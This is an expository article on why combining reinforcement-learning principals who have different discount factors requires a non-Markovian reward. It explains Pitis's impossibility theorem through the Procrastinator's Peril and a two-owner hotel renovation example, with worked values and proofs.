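# Combining principals with different discount factors into one reward: why it must be non-Markovian

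## One agent, several principals and different discount factors

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number for each thing the agent does, and it represents what someone wants. Often the agent serves several people who disagree about how much a delay matters. A household robot may serve one person who wants the kitchen clean tonight and another who cares mostly about the state of the house in ten years. Each is a principal, meaning a person, group or objective on whose behalf the agent acts, with its own rewards and its own degree of patience.

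A designer would like to combine all the principals' objectives into a single reward and then train the agent in the ordinary way. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that under mild conditions an ordinary, Markovian reward cannot combine these objectives when the principals differ in patience.

### Markov decision processes

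The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a version with finitely many states and actions. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. The word "Markov" refers to the transitions, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

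The process runs forever, so the rewards need some rule that turns an endless stream into one number. The usual rule is the discounted sum. Write $R(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The value of starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ is

$$V(s,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

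the expected total when each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step from now and 8.1 two steps from now. With a factor of 0.5 it counts as 10, 5 and 2.5. A higher factor means more patience. Engineers also tune the factor to make training easier, but here it always stands for a principal's real preference about delay.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it may use the entire history of states and actions. A counting policy uses only the current state and the number of steps taken so far, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Either kind may randomise. The simplest policies are stationary and deterministic, with one fixed action for each state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard theorem that an ordinary discounted problem with discrete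 states and finitely many actions has an optimal policy of this simplest kind.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a short argument that a stationary policy can be optimal. An agent with any optimal policy, however complicated, can take its first step and then restart the policy from the state it reaches, instead of continuing to the second step. Restarting is no worse than continuing, because the policy is optimal from every state. If the agent restarts after every step, it uses the policy's opening move for each state it meets, which is a stationary policy, and it loses nothing. Discounting extends the argument to an infinite horizon. The argument assumes that the agent ranks its possible futures from a given state the same way whenever it arrives there, and what follows depends on where that assumption fails.

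### Markovian and non-Markovian reward

A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, while a non-Markovian reward also depends on what happened earlier or on how much time has passed.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of an office robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot's state records only current requests and deliveries, its state when it delivers a cup is the same whether or not someone ordered coffee ten minutes ago, but the reward differs. A learning agent that treats this reward as Markovian will behave badly. It may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests, depending on how often people want coffee and how large the penalty is for making it.

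Adding one variable to the robot's state, "there is an open order", makes the reward Markovian, because it then depends only on the current state and action. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on how the state is described. A description that contained the complete history would make every reward Markovian, but it would be impractically large. Pitis concludes that the combined reward must be non-Markovian relative to the state description that the principals' own rewards already use.

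### Who the principals are, and why their patience differs

The clearest case is a group of people who share one agent or one asset. Pitis imagines a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, and sees no reason to assume that the two discount equally. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, list families deciding what to save, partners in a firm choosing between payouts and investment, and communities that own a natural resource together. The principals may also be successive generations, as when a system outlives its first users and serves the next ones. They may even be the competing objectives of one person. Wanting to play and wanting to get work done have different time profiles, since most of the pleasure of play comes today and most of the benefit of work comes later.

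*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) attributes such differences to people's incentives, institutional roles and strategic priorities. In the paper's example, two owners of a hotel receive identical profits from every decision. One has a discount factor of 2/3 and the other 1/3, so 6 million dollars a year from now is worth 4 million today to the first and 2 million to the second. This difference alone makes them disagree about whether to renovate.

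Small differences matter too when the discount factors are high. Pitis notes in the 2019 paper that raising the factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless income by more than 10 per cent. Two principals whose factors are the same to two decimal places can still disagree noticeably about a long project.

### Weights and Pareto indifference

The agent needs a single ranking of prospects to act on. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy followed from then on. Pitis ranks prospects rather than finished trajectories because a trajectory leaves out what could have happened. If a robot carries hot soup over a crawling baby and spills nothing, the trajectory shows no harm, but most parents would still rank that policy low.

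Write $V_i$ for the value that principal $i$ gives to a prospect. The aggregate preference, the single ranking that the agent uses for everybody, comes from a weighted sum:

$$V_{\Sigma}=\sum_i w_i V_i .$$

The number $w_i$ is principal $i$'s aggregation weight. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and plan B is worth 6 to Alice and 5 to Bob. With equal weights of 1, plan A wins by 12 to 11. If Bob's weight is doubled, plan B wins by 16 to 14. Because a person's values have no natural unit, the weight also has to convert one principal's scale into another's, and the mathematics doesn't determine what it should be.

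The main premise behind using a weighted sum is Pareto indifference, which requires the aggregate to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every principal is. For example, if neither Alice nor Bob cares whether the robot vacuums the hall before or after the kitchen, the aggregate should not favor either order. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if Pareto indifference holds, and each principal and the aggregate satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, the aggregate value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, up to an added constant, with the same weights for every state and policy.

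Pareto indifference is a weak condition that does not even require the aggregate to follow a unanimous preference. Pitis chose the weak form to allow for deviant principals. If everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the designer may want the agent to prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants, which amounts to giving the sociopath a negative weight.

### Time consistency and time invariance

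Two further properties concern what happens to a ranking as time passes. They sound alike, and economists have often treated them as the same. The definitions here follow *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015), an experimental study of choices between dated payments.

An agent is time consistent if it ranks tomorrow's plans today the same way it will rank them tomorrow. Suppose a woman says in January that she would rather have $105 on 8 March than $100 on 1 March. She is time consistent if she still prefers to wait when 1 March comes and she can take the $100.

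Time invariance means that the agent applies the same rule at every date, whatever came before. The woman is time invariant if she gives the same answer in January and in March to the question "100 dollars now, or 105 in a week?" She could be time invariant and still break her January plan, if she always takes the immediate payment.

Stationarity links the two, and it concerns choices made at a single date. In January, a stationary chooser makes the same choice between 100 now and 105 in a week as between 100 on 1 March and 105 on 8 March. Halevy proved that any two of the three properties imply the third. A person with one constant discount factor has all three, so there is no need to distinguish them in that case. Real people do not always have all three. Halevy offered students at the University of British Columbia a choice between 100 dollars at one date and sums between 99 and 110 dollars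 a week later, then asked them again some weeks later. More than half of the students were time consistent, but only about three-quarters of those made stationary choices.

Millner and Heal showed that even when every member of a group discounts exponentially, the weighted sum of their discounted utilities can be time consistent or time invariant but not both if at least two members with different discount factors always have positive weight.

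Pitis extends time consistency to Markov decision processes and calls it "dynamic consistency". An agent about to take an action must rank any two policies for what follows the same way before acting as after. Both rankings are made before the next state is drawn, so the condition applies to the lottery over next states as a whole and does not require the same ranking at each possible next state.

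### When the discount factors are equal

None of this causes any trouble while the principals share a discount factor. Write out the weighted sum and the common power of $\gamma$ comes outside the bracket:

$$\sum_i w_i\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t\gamma^t\Big[\sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The bracketed term on the right is itself a Markovian reward. The designer adds up the weighted rewards, keeps the common discount factor, and has an ordinary problem with a best stationary policy and a ranking that is both time consistent and time invariant. Bahmani and colleagues therefore first merge all principals who share a factor into one, then assume that the factors are distinct.

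The same simplification resolves a small error in the economics literature. Millner and Heal gave a condition on the weights as necessary and sufficient for time consistency. In a correction with the same title as their paper, *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Ma (2023) showed by an example that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that it becomes necessary if all the discount rates are distinct.

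When the discount factors differ, the weighted sum has no common power to factor out. If one principal has a factor of 0.9, another has a factor of 0.5, and both have a weight of 1, a unit of reward received now counts the same for either of them. Ten steps later, a unit counts for about 0.35 for the patient principal and about 0.001 for the impatient one, a ratio of roughly 357 to 1. The rate at which the sum trades one principal's reward for the other's changes at every step, even if the state never does. According to Pitis, earlier work in reinforcement learning that merged several tasks into one assumed equal time preference without justification.

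### Discount factors that depend on state and action

One might hope to rescue the single reward by making the discount factor more flexible. There are good independent reasons for doing that.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the discount factor depend on the transition, as a function $\gamma(s,a,s')$ with values from 0 to 1. The purpose is to cover both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever, which previously needed separate devices, such as an artificial final state in which nothing more happens. In White's example, a chain of three states, moving right from the last state finishes the task and returns the agent to the start. Setting the factor to 0 on that transition and to 1 everywhere else ends the sum of rewards there without an extra state. Intermediate values can also help. In a simulated taxi task with a factor of 0 at pickup, the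 agent chose its route without regard to which way the car would face afterwards and got a total reward of −8. A factor of 0.1 at pickup gave the optimal route, with a total reward of −7.7.

Pitis's 2019 argument about rationality opens with a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step before jumping is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and waiting one step before the two jumps is worth 60.

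With a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, one step along the middle path must have a reward of $70-80\gamma$, and one step along the high path a reward of $60-70\gamma$. The middle path's reward is larger by $10(1-\gamma)$, so for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, staying on the middle path forever has a higher value than staying on the high path forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the values are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path, but the original values were 0 and 50. The model can match all the original values if the discount factor varies, with 0.5 for a step on the high path, 0.875 for a step on the middle path and 0.9 elsewhere.

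The cliff values are stipulated, of course, and a sceptic could refuse them. The stronger support is a theorem. Time consistency says that the agent's values before and after an action rank the continuations identically. Two expected-utility functions that agree on every lottery can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant plays the part of the reward and the multiplier that of the discount factor:

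$$V(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',\Pi)\big],$$

where $a\Pi$ means "take action $a$, then follow policy $\Pi$". Nothing in the axioms makes the multiplier the same for every state and action. It may even exceed 1 in places, so long as the distant future fades in the end.

A fixed discount factor can still reproduce the best behaviour. Pitis proved that for any $\gamma$ below 1 there is exactly one reward function that makes the optimal policy optimal and gives it the right values. But that reward function may rank the other policies wrongly, and an agent that never quite finds the optimal policy has to rely on that ranking.

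Letting discount factors depend on state and action does not help with several principals. The 2023 impossibility theorem allows this for every discount factor, including the combined one, and also covers constant factors. The task is to build one reward and one discount factor that rank prospects as the weighted sum does and never make the agent reverse its plan.

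## How summed values fail when the agent replans

The smallest example of the problem, which Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, has one state and two actions. Each day an agent either plays or works, and neither choice changes what it can do the next day. Its two principals are objectives of one person. The play objective rewards only play, at 0.5 per day, and has a discount factor of 0.5. The work objective rewards only work, at 0.3 per day, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Both have an aggregation weight of 1, so the value of a plan is the sum of its values to the two objectives.

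A constant reward $r$ that continues forever has a value of $r/(1-\gamma)$, so playing every day is worth 0.5/0.5 = 1.00 and working every day is worth 0.3/0.1 = 3.00. If the agent plays once and then works forever, it gets 0.5 today, and the work is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 because it starts a day later, for a total of 3.20. A second day of play adds 0.25 but delays the work again, which reduces its value to 2.43.

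| Plan | Value to play objective | Value to work objective | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

### Adding the values afresh each day

On the first day, the agent picks the plan worth 3.20, which is to play that day and start working the next. Suppose that on the second morning it adds up the values again, with both weights back at 1. It is in the same state with the same options, so it gets the same four sums and picks the same plan. It therefore plays again that day, and every day after it. Each morning it rejects always working because a better plan seems to be available, and it ends up with 1.00, a third of what always working would have given it.

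The agent reverses its plan because it resets the weights when it replans. On the first day, it values play on the second day at 0.25 and work at 0.27, so it plans to work. When it starts afresh on the second day, it values play at 0.5 and work at 0.3, so it plays instead. This agent is time invariant but not time consistent, whereas an agent that carried the discounted weights over from the first day would stick to its plan.

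*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) calls an agent "naive" if it assumes its future self will value the options as it does now. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow.

In the best-known economic model of such delay, the cause is a bias in one person. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) retells economist George Akerlof's story of a package he kept meaning to send. Sending it has a one-time cost $c$, and each day of delay costs $x$. A cost that falls today feels $b$ times as large as it is. Sending it today therefore seems to cost $bc$, while sending it tomorrow seems to cost $c+x$. If $bc$ is larger than $c+x$, he waits, and he faces the same comparison the next day.

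The Procrastinator's Peril can occur without such a bias. The agent discounts each objective exponentially, and if it served only one of them, it would never reverse a plan. The inconsistency appears only when it adds the two values again each time it replans. According to *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), if the members of a group differ at all in time preference, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. Pareto efficiency means never choosing a plan when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. The result assumes time invariance, and a weighted sum can be time-consistent without it.

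Predicting its own behaviour doesn't necessarily help the agent either. Suppose it knows that it will play from tomorrow onward whatever it does today. Working today then adds 0.3 to the total, playing adds 0.5, and the choice affects nothing else. The agent therefore plays, even though its forecast is now accurate. It would have a reason to work only if its later behaviour depended on what it did today.

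*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that does even worse. It can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and keeps growing. The agent gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next one, and ignores later ones. At the first step it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second, but at the second it prefers to wait for 3/4, and so on, so it never collects anything.

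Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, saw the same pattern in a simulated planner. At any step, the planner could take a reward of 4 or give up small rewards for six steps in a row and receive 1,000 at the sixth. Over 200 steps, always pursuing the large reward brought 33,000. With one setting of a hyperbolic discount function, in which the penalty for each extra step of delay shrinks as the delay grows, the planner planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one. Because it repeated this plan at every step, it never set out and finished with 792.

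The paper's formula gives a value of about 100 for setting out at once with the parameters used in this run, and about 89 for taking the small reward first, so an exact planner would have set out immediately. The planner in the run estimated values by random sampling, and errors in those estimates may have caused the delay. The run illustrates perpetual delay, but it is poor evidence of which parameters cause it.

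### A test based on the sign of the gain

The Procrastinator's Peril also provides a way to recognise the problem before any agent is trained. Start from the plan of always working, and change one day, step $t$, from work to play. Counting from step 0, the change in the summed value is

$$g_t = 0.5\cdot 0.5^{t} - 0.3\cdot 0.9^{t}.$$

| Step | Value of play | Value of work | Gain from playing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
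| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | +0.200 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 | −0.118 |

The gain is positive at step 0 and negative at every later step. Each day's choice contributes separately to the total, so playing on the first day only is the best of all possible plans, not just of the four above.

Now suppose that a designer replaces the two objectives with one Markovian reward and a fixed discount factor $\gamma$. The gain from playing at step $t$ becomes

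$$\gamma^{t}\,[R(\text{play})-R(\text{work})].$$

The bracket is the same at every step and $\gamma^t$ is never negative, so the gain cannot be positive at one step and negative at another. The best policy is therefore to play forever or work forever, whichever has the larger reward. If a designer keeps the numbers 0.5 and 0.3 and chooses a common discount factor, the agent always plays, whatever the factor.

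The same test applies to any change in the agent's behaviour that leaves all later states the same. The test is to multiply each principal's gain or loss from the change by that principal's discount factor once for every step of delay, then add the results. If the sum changes sign as the delay grows, no Markovian reward with a fixed discount factor can represent the principals' combined values. With two principals, this happens when one gains, the other loses, and the less patient one has more at stake at the start. Here the stakes are 0.5 and 0.3, and each step of delay shifts their ratio by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of work, so a single step reverses the sign.

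The test can miss cases. If a day of work earned a reward of 0.6, working would be better every day, so always working would be the best plan. But a day of play would reduce the value by 0.10 at step 0 and by 0.29 at step 1. Under a fixed discount factor below 1, the reduction would have to shrink with delay. A Markovian reward could therefore produce the right best policy but would still rank some other policies wrongly.

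### The tail argument

Giving play and work different discount factors doesn't solve the problem. The value of a plan is then the reward for its first action plus that action's discount factor times the value of the rest of the plan, called its tail.

Suppose a Markovian reward made "play, then always work" the best plan. Then "always work" would have to be a best plan from the second day on, because otherwise the agent could improve the whole plan by replacing that part. But the state is the same on both days, so a Markovian reward ranks the plans the same way on both. "Always work" would therefore also have to be a best plan on the first day, but under the summed values it is worth 3.00 and "play, then always work" is worth 3.20.

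The one exception would be a discount factor of 0 for play, but the summed values rule it out. With a factor of 0, nothing after a day of play would count, so any tail would be as good as any other. Playing once and playing twice before working would then have exactly the same value, but their summed values are 3.20 and 3.18.

The argument applies to any problem in which the best plan returns the agent to a state where it should act differently than it did before. It assumes that the rest of the best plan is still best once the agent has carried out the first part. Pitis adopts this assumption, called time consistency, as an axiom. The general proof covers many states and objectives and does not depend on this example's numbers.

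### Two hotel owners

In the Procrastinator's Peril, the two objectives reward different actions. The hotel example by Bahmani and colleagues shows that a difference in patience is enough by itself. The two owners have identical incomes and differ only in their discount factors, 2/3 and 1/3. Each earns 3 million dollars a year until they renovate. Each pays 1 million in the year of the renovation and earns 6 million in every later year.

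For the patient owner, renovating at once is worth −1 + 12 = 11 million, and never renovating is worth 9 million. For the impatient owner, the values are −1 + 3 = 2 million and 4.5 million. The patient owner would therefore renovate immediately, and the impatient owner never would. If they wait $k$ years first, their total welfare in millions is

$$13.5 + 2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k} - 2.5\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{k}.$$

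The 13.5 is the total from never renovating. The 2 is the patient owner's gain from renovation, and the 2.5 is the impatient owner's loss. Both shrink as the renovation date moves further away, but the loss shrinks faster.

| Years of waiting | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
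| Never renovate | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait two years and then renovate, for a total of 14.11. (An appendix to the paper gives 14.2, which is a rounding error.) Renovation changes the later states, so the sign test has to include its effect on future income. The first year of waiting adds 1.00 to the total and the second adds 0.11, but a third would subtract 0.11.

A compromise discount factor would not produce this plan either. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* credits the economist Robert Strotz with the idea of dealing with inconsistency by replacing the troublesome discount function with an exponential one. If both owners had the same factor $\lambda$, waiting $k$ years would be worth

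$$\frac{3+\lambda^{k}(7\lambda-4)}{1-\lambda}$$

to each of them. When $\lambda$ is above 4/7, the second term in the numerator is positive and shrinks with delay, so they should renovate immediately. When $\lambda$ is below 4/7, they should never renovate. At exactly 4/7, every date is equally good. No common factor makes a two-year wait better than the alternatives.

Because the owners' incomes are identical, the pair is equivalent to a single investor who multiplies income $t$ years away by $(2/3)^t+(1/3)^t$. The multipliers for the first four years are 2, 1, 0.56 and 0.33, so the factor from one year to the next rises from 0.50 to 0.56 to 0.60, and it approaches 2/3 as $t$ grows. This factor also rises under hyperbolic discounting. In an example from *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with general discount functions, it goes from 1/2 at the first step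 to 10/11 at the tenth. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that restarts its discount function at every step can be time consistent in all environments only if the function is geometric, meaning that the factor is the same at every step. The sum of two different geometric functions is not geometric, so owners who restart this sum each year are not guaranteed to be time consistent.

If the owners recalculate every year with fresh weights, the best plan each year is to wait two more years, so they never renovate, and they get 13.5. Predicting this would not change their choice, because renovating now is worth 13 in total and any plan that starts with another year of waiting is worth at least 13.5.

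In both examples, replanning gives the less patient principal its favourite outcome, which is endless play in one and an unrenovated hotel in the other. An agent that replans from scratch at each step always acts before the less patient principal's weight has decayed.

### Randomising, and the size of the losses

A stationary policy cannot count years, but it can randomise. Suppose the owners wait with probability $q$ each year and otherwise renovate. An owner with discount factor $\lambda$, for whom immediate renovation is worth $I$, then has an expected value of

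$$V=\frac{3q+(1-q)I}{1-q\lambda}.$$

With $q=3/4$, this is 10 for the patient owner and 3.67 for the impatient one, 13.67 in total. Bahmani and colleagues report the same total but mistakenly give the probability of waiting as 1/4, which is the probability of renovating. Waiting with probability 1/4 gives only 13.25, which is worse than never renovating. The best probability of waiting, about 0.81, raises the total only slightly, to 13.68.

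Randomising helps the owners because it spreads the renovation date over several years, including the good ones. It does not help in the Procrastinator's Peril, because play is worthwhile only on the first day and randomising spreads it evenly over all days. If the agent plays with probability $p$ every day, the summed value is $3-2p$, so the best stationary policy is to work every day.

| Example | Best plan | Best stationary policy | Replanning with fresh weights |
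| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procrastinator's Peril | 3.20 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Hotel | 14.11 | 13.68 | 13.50 |

The best stationary policy falls about 6 per cent short of the best value in the Procrastinator's Peril and 3 per cent short in the hotel. *Decoupling Time and Risk* also found a disadvantage in learning experiments, where a method that allowed the policy to change over time reached high returns faster and performed better overall than an earlier method that forced it to be stationary. Those experiments had a single agent with a non-exponential discount function, not several principals.

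The loss from replanning is about 69 per cent in the Procrastinator's Peril but only 4 per cent in the hotel, where doing nothing still brings a good income. In the hotel, the replanning agent never renovates, which is also the best deterministic stationary policy.

The loss from replanning can be far larger when one principal is very patient. If the work objective's discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and nothing else changes, always working is worth 30.0 and playing once before working is worth 30.2. The stationary policy still loses only 0.2, but the replanning agent still plays every day and gets 1.00.

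## Why no Markovian reward can represent the aggregate

The Procrastinator's Peril and the hotel are examples with specific numbers. A few lines of algebra give a general result for problems with one state and fixed discount factors, and Pitis's theorem extends it to problems with many states, random transitions and varying discount factors.

### A proof for one state

Suppose an agent has one state and chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$, at every step. It serves two principals, whose discount factors are $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Start from the plan of always choosing $b$, and switch to $a$ at step $t$ only. The summed value changes by

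$$D(t)=A\gamma_1^{t}+B\gamma_2^{t}.$$

$A$ is the first principal's gain from a switch at step 0, multiplied by that principal's aggregation weight, and $B$ is the same quantity for the second principal. Either may be negative.

Now suppose that some Markovian reward $R$ with a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ ranks all plans, and all lotteries over plans, exactly as the summed value does. The two sets of values can then differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier, so the change under $R$ must be proportional to $D(t)$. But the change under $R$ is $[R(a)-R(b)]\gamma^{t}$, which shrinks by the same factor at every step. $D(t)$ would therefore have to be a geometric sequence, and in a geometric sequence the first term times the third equals the square of the second. For the summed value, multiplying out gives

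$$D(0)D(2)-D(1)^2=AB(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)^2.$$

The right-hand side is zero only if $A$ or $B$ is zero or the two discount factors are equal. So if both principals care about the switch and their discount factors differ at all, no Markovian reward matches the summed value. With the work-and-play numbers, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (−0.3) × 0.4² = −0.024.

The principals don't have to disagree about the action. If both prefer $a$, then $A$ and $B$ are both positive, so the product $AB$ is still nonzero even though the gain never changes sign and the sign test detects no problem.

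Letting the combined discount factor depend on the action doesn't help either. The agent chooses $b$ on each of the $t$ steps before the switch, so the factor for $b$ multiplies the change $t$ times, and the sequence is still geometric. With more than two principals, $D(t)$ has one term for each distinct discount factor. $D(t)$ can be geometric only if all but one of these terms are zero, because no sequence $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ is a linear combination of such sequences with other factors.

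### The theorem and its axioms

This algebra assumes the aggregate is a weighted sum. Pitis, who published the theorem at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, starts with more basic assumptions, four axioms about preferences.

The first axiom is that preferences over lotteries of prospects are rational in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's sense, which has four parts. Asymmetry means that if $p$ is better than $q$, then $q$ is not better than $p$. Negative transitivity means that if $p$ is no better than $q$, and $q$ is no better than $r$, then $p$ is no better than $r$. Independence means that if $p$ is better than $q$, a gamble with some chance of $p$ and otherwise $r$ is better than the same gamble with $q$ in place of $p$. Continuity means that no prospect is infinitely good or bad. If $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, a gamble with a small enough chance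 of $r$ and otherwise $p$ is still better than $q$, and a gamble with a small enough chance of $p$ and otherwise $r$ is still worse than $q$.

The second axiom is time consistency. Write $T(s,a)$ for the lottery over next states that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\succ$ for "is better than". For any two policies $\Pi$ and $\Omega$,

$$(s,a\Pi)\succ(s,a\Omega)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad(T(s,a),\Pi)\succ(T(s,a),\Omega).$$

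The left side is the ranking before the agent acts, and the right side is the ranking just afterwards.

The third axiom is Pareto indifference. The fourth combines two technical conditions, unrestricted domain and sensitivity. Unrestricted domain requires the aggregation method to produce a ranking for every set of principals whose own preferences satisfy the first two axioms. Sensitivity requires that each principal's preferences can affect the result, so no aggregation weight is zero.

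Suppose there are three distinct policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two. The theorem is that if the principals can have any preferences that satisfy the first two axioms, no aggregate preference can satisfy all four.

### The results behind the proof

The proof combines three older results. One is the expected-utility theorem: a ranking of lotteries satisfies the first axiom exactly when there is a value function $V$ for which the better lottery always has the higher expected $V$. If there is a best and a worst prospect, $V$ can assign 1 to the best and 0 to the worst. A prospect exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst then gets 0.7. Any other two numbers in the same order would also work, so $V$ is unique only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

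Adding time consistency gives the generalised Bellman form described earlier, in which each action in each state has its own reward and its own discount factor for everything that follows.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derived nearly the same form from preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories. They replaced time consistency with an axiom called memorylessness, under which the agent can ignore the trajectory so far when comparing what could come next. Each transition then has a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. Recovering the ordinary undiscounted sum of rewards requires a further axiom.

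The remaining result is Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that under Pareto indifference the aggregate is a weighted sum of the principals' values, up to a constant. Each lottery has a list of the principals' values, such as (10, 2) for Alice and Bob. If two lotteries have the same list, every principal is indifferent between them, so the aggregate must be indifferent too. The aggregate value therefore depends only on the list. A fair coin toss between a lottery with the list (10, 2) and one with the list (6, 5) has the list (8, 3.5), and by expected utility its aggregate value must be halfway between theirs. With other odds, it must be the average of their aggregate values weighted by those odds. A function of the list that preserves weighted averages in this way is a weighted sum of the list's entries plus a constant.

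If the individual values and the aggregate value are all to be expected utilities, any transformation applied to the individual values before adding them must be linear. This rules out adding their square roots to favour the worse-off principal, although Pitis notes that machine-learning papers occasionally cite theorems that allow such transformations.

### The general proof

Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$, and consider three policies the agent could follow afterwards, $\Pi$, $\Omega$ and $\Lambda$. Under unrestricted domain, we can choose any preferences for the principals that satisfy the first two axioms. The values below are one convenient choice, with the value of $\Lambda$ set to 0 for both principals.

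| What follows action $a$ | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\Pi$ | 1 | −1 |
| $\Lambda$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\Omega$ | −1 | 3 |
| $\Pi$ with probability 1/2, otherwise $\Omega$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\Pi$ with probability 3/4, otherwise $\Omega$ | 0.5 | 0 |

Alice is indifferent between $\Lambda$ and the even mixture, while Bob prefers the mixture by 1. Before action $a$, the difference in aggregate value between planning the mixture and planning $\Lambda$ depends only on what follows $a$, because both plans begin with $a$ and the immediate rewards cancel.

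There are two ways to calculate that difference. One is to apply Harsanyi's theorem to the whole plans, which splits the aggregate value into Alice's and Bob's values, and then to discount each with its owner's factor. Alice contributes nothing, and Bob contributes $w_B\gamma_B(s,a)$. The other is to discount the aggregate value first, with the aggregate discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)$, and apply Harsanyi's theorem to what follows. That gives $w_B\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)$. Both calculations are valid, so the answers must agree:

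$$w_B\,\gamma_B(s,a)=w_B\,\gamma_\Sigma(s,a).$$

Sensitivity ensures that $w_B$ is not zero, so the aggregate discount factor equals Bob's. In the three-to-one mixture it is Bob who is indifferent, and Alice who gains 0.5. The same two calculations then give

$$0.5\,w_A\,\gamma_A(s,a)=0.5\,w_A\,\gamma_\Sigma(s,a),$$

and the aggregate factor equals Alice's as well. Alice and Bob must therefore have the same discount factor. But the axioms allow Alice to be more patient than Bob, and in that case no aggregate preference exists.

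When Alice is indifferent between two futures, only Bob's preference counts, so the aggregate must discount the difference between them as Bob does. Likewise, it must discount as Alice does when Bob is indifferent. A Markovian aggregate has only one discount factor for action $a$ in state $s$, so it cannot match both.

### Where the Markov assumption enters

The Markovian assumption enters through the definition of a prospect, which includes no record of how the agent reached its starting state. A ranking of prospects must therefore be the same after every history. The word "Markovian" does not appear in the axioms, and as Pitis points out, the proofs never use the assumption explicitly.

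This matters where the proof uses the same weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ before and after the action. Harsanyi's theorem gives one list of weights for all prospects in a single ranking, so the same weights apply to prospects that start in $s$ and those that start in the next state if both belong to one ranking.

Real choices never require such a ranking, because an agent in the kitchen chooses between plans that start in the kitchen and never has to compare them with plans that start in the hall. To make the comparison meaningful, Pitis in 2019 imagined an agent that chooses before it knows its starting state, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. The approach also required an assumption called Markov preference, that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the time or on what came before. One practical justification was that typical reinforcement-learning agents,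 such as the deep-learning agent DQN, have this restriction anyway.

The assumption holds for any single principal with a Markovian reward, because that principal always ranks the futures from a given state in the same way. The theorem shows that it can hold for each principal and still fail for their aggregate. If the aggregate is allowed to rank the same futures differently after different histories, its weights can change from one step to the next, and the two calculations no longer imply that the discount factors are equal.

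### What happens when one requirement goes

Each requirement rules out something that would otherwise be available.

| Requirement dropped | What becomes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility | A ranking by one principal's values, with the others' used only to break ties, which violates continuity |
| Time consistency | A sum with fresh weights at every step, and the reversed plans that come with it |
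| Pareto indifference | A compromise discount factor for everyone |
| Unrestricted domain | An ordinary weighted sum of rewards, for principals who happen to have equal discount factors |
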